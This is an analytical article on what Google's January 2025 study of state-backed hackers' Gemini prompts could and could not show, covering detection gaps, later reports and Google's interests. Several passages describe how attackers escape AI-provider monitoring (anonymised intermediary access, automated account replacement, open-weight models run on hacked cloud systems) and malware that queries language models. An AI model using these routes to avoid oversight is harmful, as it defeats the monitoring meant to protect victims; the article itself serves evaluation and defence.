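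Attackers were also exploiting more new flaws. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. The count doesn't show how many AI helped to find, and a single month may be unusual. But GTIG thought attackers might gain more by using AI on flaws that already had patches, because a patch narrows the search. If that is right, attackers with better AI may have less reason to look for new ones.

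Hultquist described the situation in much the same way that month, in remarks quoted by Matthews. He said attackers mostly weren't using groundbreaking methods and were "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". Google's January 2025 report had made almost the same point, that AI let attackers move "faster and at higher volume", but offered it as a reason to think that AI was not yet a game-changer. In November 2026 Hultquist warned that security teams would need more automated defences to keep up, and Google announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". The distinction between productivity gains and novel capabilities still describes most attackers' methods fairly well, but it has become a poor guide to how much danger they pose.

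## What Gemini's usage records can and cannot show

GTIG's statement that it did not see attackers developing novel capabilities applies to the prompts its analysts examined. In an April 2025 edition of *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, Sandra Joyce, the vice president in charge of Google Threat Intelligence, described the Gemini findings and then wrote that attackers were enhancing traditional tactics "instead of inventing brand new attack methods using AI". This broader claim covers all use of AI by attackers, although the evidence came only from Gemini.

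GTIG did not see any group use AI to develop a new kind of attack in 2024. This is good evidence that no group did so only if GTIG would probably have noticed. It probably would have if it tracked the group and the group did the work in Gemini's web application. In other cases the chance was much lower, and sometimes it was zero.

### Groups that Google could not match to an account

Google analysed only "known APT actors" whose activity it could connect to Gemini. A group could be missing because Google did not know of it, or because it used accounts and machines that Google could not link to it. Both are more likely if the group is careful, and careful groups may also be more skilled.

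Suppose, for illustration, that 60 hacking groups use Gemini, and that GTIG detects 42 of them and misses 18. The 42 matches the minimum count for the four countries Google described, but the rest of the example is invented. Suppose also that three of the 60 groups have developed a novel capability with Gemini's help, and that GTIG would recognise it in any group it detected.

If detection has nothing to do with skill, the chance that all three are among the 18 missed groups is 18/60 × 17/59 × 16/58, or about 2.4%. Finding nothing among the 42 would then be strong evidence against there being three such groups. GTIG could still easily miss a single such group, which would have a 30% chance of being among the 18. But if the three most capable groups also hide best, and each has a 90% chance of escaping detection, GTIG would miss all three about 73% of the time, so finding nothing would be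 very weak evidence against their existence.

Google published nothing that shows which case is closer to the truth. The study included well-known groups such as APT41 and APT42, so it wasn't limited to obscure amateurs. But in May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported that attackers were getting anonymised access to premium AI models through intermediary services, and registering and replacing accounts automatically. GTIG described this mainly as a way around usage limits and costs, but it would also make accounts harder to match to groups. It is unclear how common the practice was in 2024.

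### AI use outside the Gemini web application

Even a group that GTIG knew well could do most of its AI work outside Gemini. For example, GTIG had detected APT43, a North Korean group, using several publicly available language models. GTIG wrote in the January report that the group's purpose was "not clear", presumably because GTIG could not read what the group typed into other companies' products.

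The study also left out Gemini's application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to the model without the chatbot. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) described HONESTCUE, malware that sent a fixed request to Gemini through the API and ran the code it got back. GTIG learned of it from samples of the malware and could not connect it to any group it tracked. GTIG said the request would probably not look malicious to someone who didn't know about the malware. A study of known groups' conversations in the web application would have missed HONESTCUE because the malware used the API and was not linked to a known group.

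A larger gap is that Gemini's records don't cover attackers' use of other companies' models. PROMPTSTEAL, the malware that APT28 used against Ukraine, got its commands from a Qwen model through the hosting platform Hugging Face, according to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*. This fits the suggestion that Russian groups made little use of Gemini because they preferred other models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese-backed group had used its model, Claude, to try to break into about 30 companies, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at four to six decision points per attempt, according to MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026*. Gemini's records would not reveal such a campaign, or the zero-day exploit of May 2026 that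 GTIG believes criminals made without Gemini.

A group can also avoid AI companies. In September 2026 Google reported that UNC6508, a China-linked espionage group, was suspected of installing an open-weight model, which anyone can download, inside cloud systems it had broken into. This gave the group free computing power, and SiliconANGLE noted that its prompts were not subject to the monitoring on commercial APIs. Ticong (2026) pointed out in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* that detection then depended more on the victims' own security. That is not very reassuring, because some of the group's earlier break-ins had gone unnoticed for more than a year. Google traced the group's attacks back to 2023, before the period covered by the January 2025 study, though there is no evidence that the group was running its own models then.

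These cases show that attackers can do important AI work where the study's method could not have found it. They all came to light after the study, so they aren't evidence that GTIG's analysts overlooked anything in 2024. GTIG has since widened its search. Its May 2026 report also drew on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins, and GTIG described the September report as covering "Gemini and other non-Google tools". Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI*, listed a similar mix of evidence.

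This makes the later reports more informative but harder to compare with the first one. Some of the apparent growth in new techniques since January 2025 may come from looking in more places. The wider search probably doesn't explain most of the growth, since Mandiant was already investigating break-ins in 2024 and GTIG would have had good reason to mention AI-driven malware if it had found any.

### What attackers did with the answers

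A prompt shows what someone asked for, but not what they did next. The January report linked a few North Korean requests to earlier campaigns, but it did not systematically trace whether Gemini's answers were used in later attacks.

By February 2026 GTIG was somewhat better able to connect misuse of Gemini to real operations, and wrote of "direct and indirect links" between them. Its clearest case was UNC6418, a group it has not attributed to any country. The group used Gemini to look for sensitive account credentials and email addresses. Shortly afterwards, GTIG saw it target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. A less direct case involved the Chinese group Temp.HEX, which used Gemini to gather information on particular people, including some in Pakistan. GTIG did not see Temp.HEX attack the people it had researched, but the group soon went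 after similar targets in Pakistan.

The UNC6418 case makes the research requests in the January report look more serious because it shows that such requests can come just before an attack. It doesn't show that Gemini supplied the addresses or that the phishing worked.

The lack of follow-up weakens both halves of Google's conclusion. Google could not measure how much time the groups saved, so its claim of productivity gains is plausible but unquantified. It also could not rule out that someone had combined several ordinary answers into something new. For example, a programmer who asks about encryption on Monday and event logs on Thursday may be building a tool that Google could not identify from either question alone.

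Operators asked Gemini to help create articles and other propaganda, but as late as May 2026, GTIG had not found any of this material online. The operators may have published some of it without GTIG recognising it, or they may never have used it.

### Shares without totals, dates or rules

Google reported that Iranian groups sent three quarters of the information operations (IO) prompts, but not how many prompts there were. Suppose, using invented totals, that there were 400. Iran's eight groups would have sent 300 of them, an average of fewer than 40 each. If one operator in another country had sent 200 more, Iran's share would have fallen from 75% to 50%. With a total of 40,000, the same 200 prompts would have lowered it only to 74.6%. If the real total was small, Iran's share could reflect the habits of a few people.

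The total number of prompts also affects how much can be concluded from not finding a behaviour. If a random sample of *n* prompts contains no examples of it, a standard rule of thumb is that its true rate is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. That is one prompt in 133 for a sample of 400, and about one in 13,000 for a sample of 40,000. The rule overstates what Google's records can rule out, because the prompts came in clusters from the same people and were not a random sample of attackers' use of AI. Even a very low rate could matter, since developing a new technique might take only a few conversations.

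In February 2026, GTIG reported that one campaign to copy Gemini's reasoning abilities had involved more than 100,000 prompts, so it is able to count them. It may have had good reasons to withhold figures for individual hacking groups in the January 2025 report, since these could show attackers how much of their activity it had noticed, but a single total for the whole study would have revealed much less.

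The missing dates make it hard to know which models the conclusion applies to. A request that failed in January 2024 might have succeeded with a newer model that December. Dated figures could also have shown whether attackers became more ambitious during the year, which would help predict their behaviour better than a single overall summary.

Google also did not publish rules for sorting the prompts into categories, so an outsider given the same prompts could not repeat the analysis.

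### The study of 12,000 attempts

In March 2025 Google's AI research laboratory, DeepMind, published the study by Rodriguez and colleagues, which analysed over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from more than 20 countries, and sorted examples by stage of attack. Separately, ten Google security experts estimated what it would cost to repeat 13 major past attacks without AI, which gives a rough idea of where AI would save attackers the most.

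| Stage | Examples of attempted AI use | Average share of attack cost |
|---|---|---|
| Researching the victim | Studying defence organisations and known flaws | 19% |
| Preparing a malicious tool | Adding encryption to malware, inventing company profiles | 36% |
| Delivery and exploitation | Writing fraudulent business emails, researching flaws | 18% |
| Installing malware | Deploying an Outlook add-in unnoticed | 3% |
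| Communicating with the compromised machine | Reading Windows event logs remotely | 6% |
| Achieving the goal | Finding sensitive documents, taking data from Gmail | 18% |

The study charted how common different techniques were within the research stage, but it gave no counts for comparing stages, so it can't show in which stage attackers used AI most.

Rodriguez and colleagues named the January report's Gemini dataset as one of their sources, and several of their examples match it almost word for word, so their 12,000 attempts don't independently confirm the January findings either. They also included business email compromise, which Google had discussed in January using evidence from outside Gemini. The researchers did not say how much the two datasets overlap, so 12,000 can't be used as the total missing from the January study.

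The examples also show how much the results depend on the way requests are categorized. The study listed attempts to reverse-engineer a security product under both research and exploitation. It listed brainstorming for a public relations campaign under the preparation of malicious tools, although the January report had described the same request as Russian propaganda work.

The study's test of what a model could do is more useful. The researchers gave an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 hacking challenges that were not publicly available and allowed it up to 30 commands for each. It solved 11: six of the ten easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. They judged that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

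This evidence doesn't depend on detecting misuse, so it is also relevant to groups that GTIG could not see. If Gemini was this limited, a skilled group with an undetected account probably could not have got a breakthrough from it. But the model worked alone in the test, and a skilled hacker might have got more out of it. The result also covers only one model, and attackers could use others.

### Review by a language model

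GTIG's analysts used a language model to help examine the prompts, and Google gave no error rate for it. The model's mistakes could have been serious if it chose which prompts people read, because nobody would have caught the ones it wrongly passed over. They would have mattered much less if it only summarised prompts that analysts also read. A new technique might be especially easy to miss, because the model would have had no earlier examples to compare it with.

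*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) gives some reason for caution about such tools. It tested language models on 350 real reports on hacking groups, averaging 3,009 words, and found that the models did poorly at extracting information from them. One earlier test used inputs averaging only 163 words. Messages to a chatbot are usually shorter than these reports, so the 2025 result is only indirect evidence about GTIG's review.

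Google has checked its tools in other work. Joyce wrote that Gemini helped staff write summaries of security incidents 51% faster, and that reviewers in blind evaluations found better quality. A similar check, in which analysts labelled a sample of attackers' prompts independently of the model, would have given readers an error rate.

### Google's interest in the result

Google made Gemini, judged how much it had helped attackers, and sells threat intelligence and security products. Its February 2026 report opened with an invitation to contact the company for a demonstration. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), published the same day as GTIG's November 2026 report on autonomous attacks, promoted a product that uses Gemini to defend against such attacks.

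Google makes Gemini, so it benefits if attackers seem to get little out of the model, which fits the January 2025 finding. But it also sells security products, so it benefits if attackers seem dangerous, which fits the November 2026 finding. Readers therefore can't correct for bias simply by assuming that Google always understates the threat.

Only Google has Gemini's usage records, so without its report the public would know much less. That is a good reason to welcome the report, but it doesn't make Google's judgements more reliable, and nobody else can check them against the records.

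Google published material that made Gemini look bad. It disclosed that Gemini had produced phishing text for APT42 and webcam code for a North Korean group, and in February 2026 it added that APT42 was using Gemini to develop new malware. A company concerned only with its image would probably have left these out. Still, Google chose which examples to publish, and its most reassuring claim, that there were no novel capabilities, is the hardest for an outsider to test.

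Outside researchers sometimes find misuse of Gemini. The security firm ESET first identified PROMPTSPY, Android malware that used Gemini to operate infected phones, and GTIG later found more functions in it. But outside researchers have nothing comparable to the program ESET examined when the misuse takes place in a chatbot conversation.

Check Point, Microsoft and OpenAI agree with Google's broad findings, so Google is unlikely to have badly distorted what it saw. But other AI companies have a similar interest in their own results. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, is also a company's account of how people misused its own model, though it does state the period it covers, December 2025 to August 2026.

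No independent assessment of Google's January 2025 report appears to have been published. The closest research addresses other questions. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) studied AI companies' policies for receiving reports of flaws in their products. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviewed sources of information about attacks on AI systems and found gaps and quality problems.

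To check the January report's conclusion properly, outside researchers would need at least a sample of the prompts and Gemini's replies, which only Google can provide. Public records cannot replace this data. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, held 1,366 distinct incidents by March 2026, but it relies heavily on media coverage and public submissions, so a hacker's private conversation with Gemini is unlikely to appear there unless Google discloses it.
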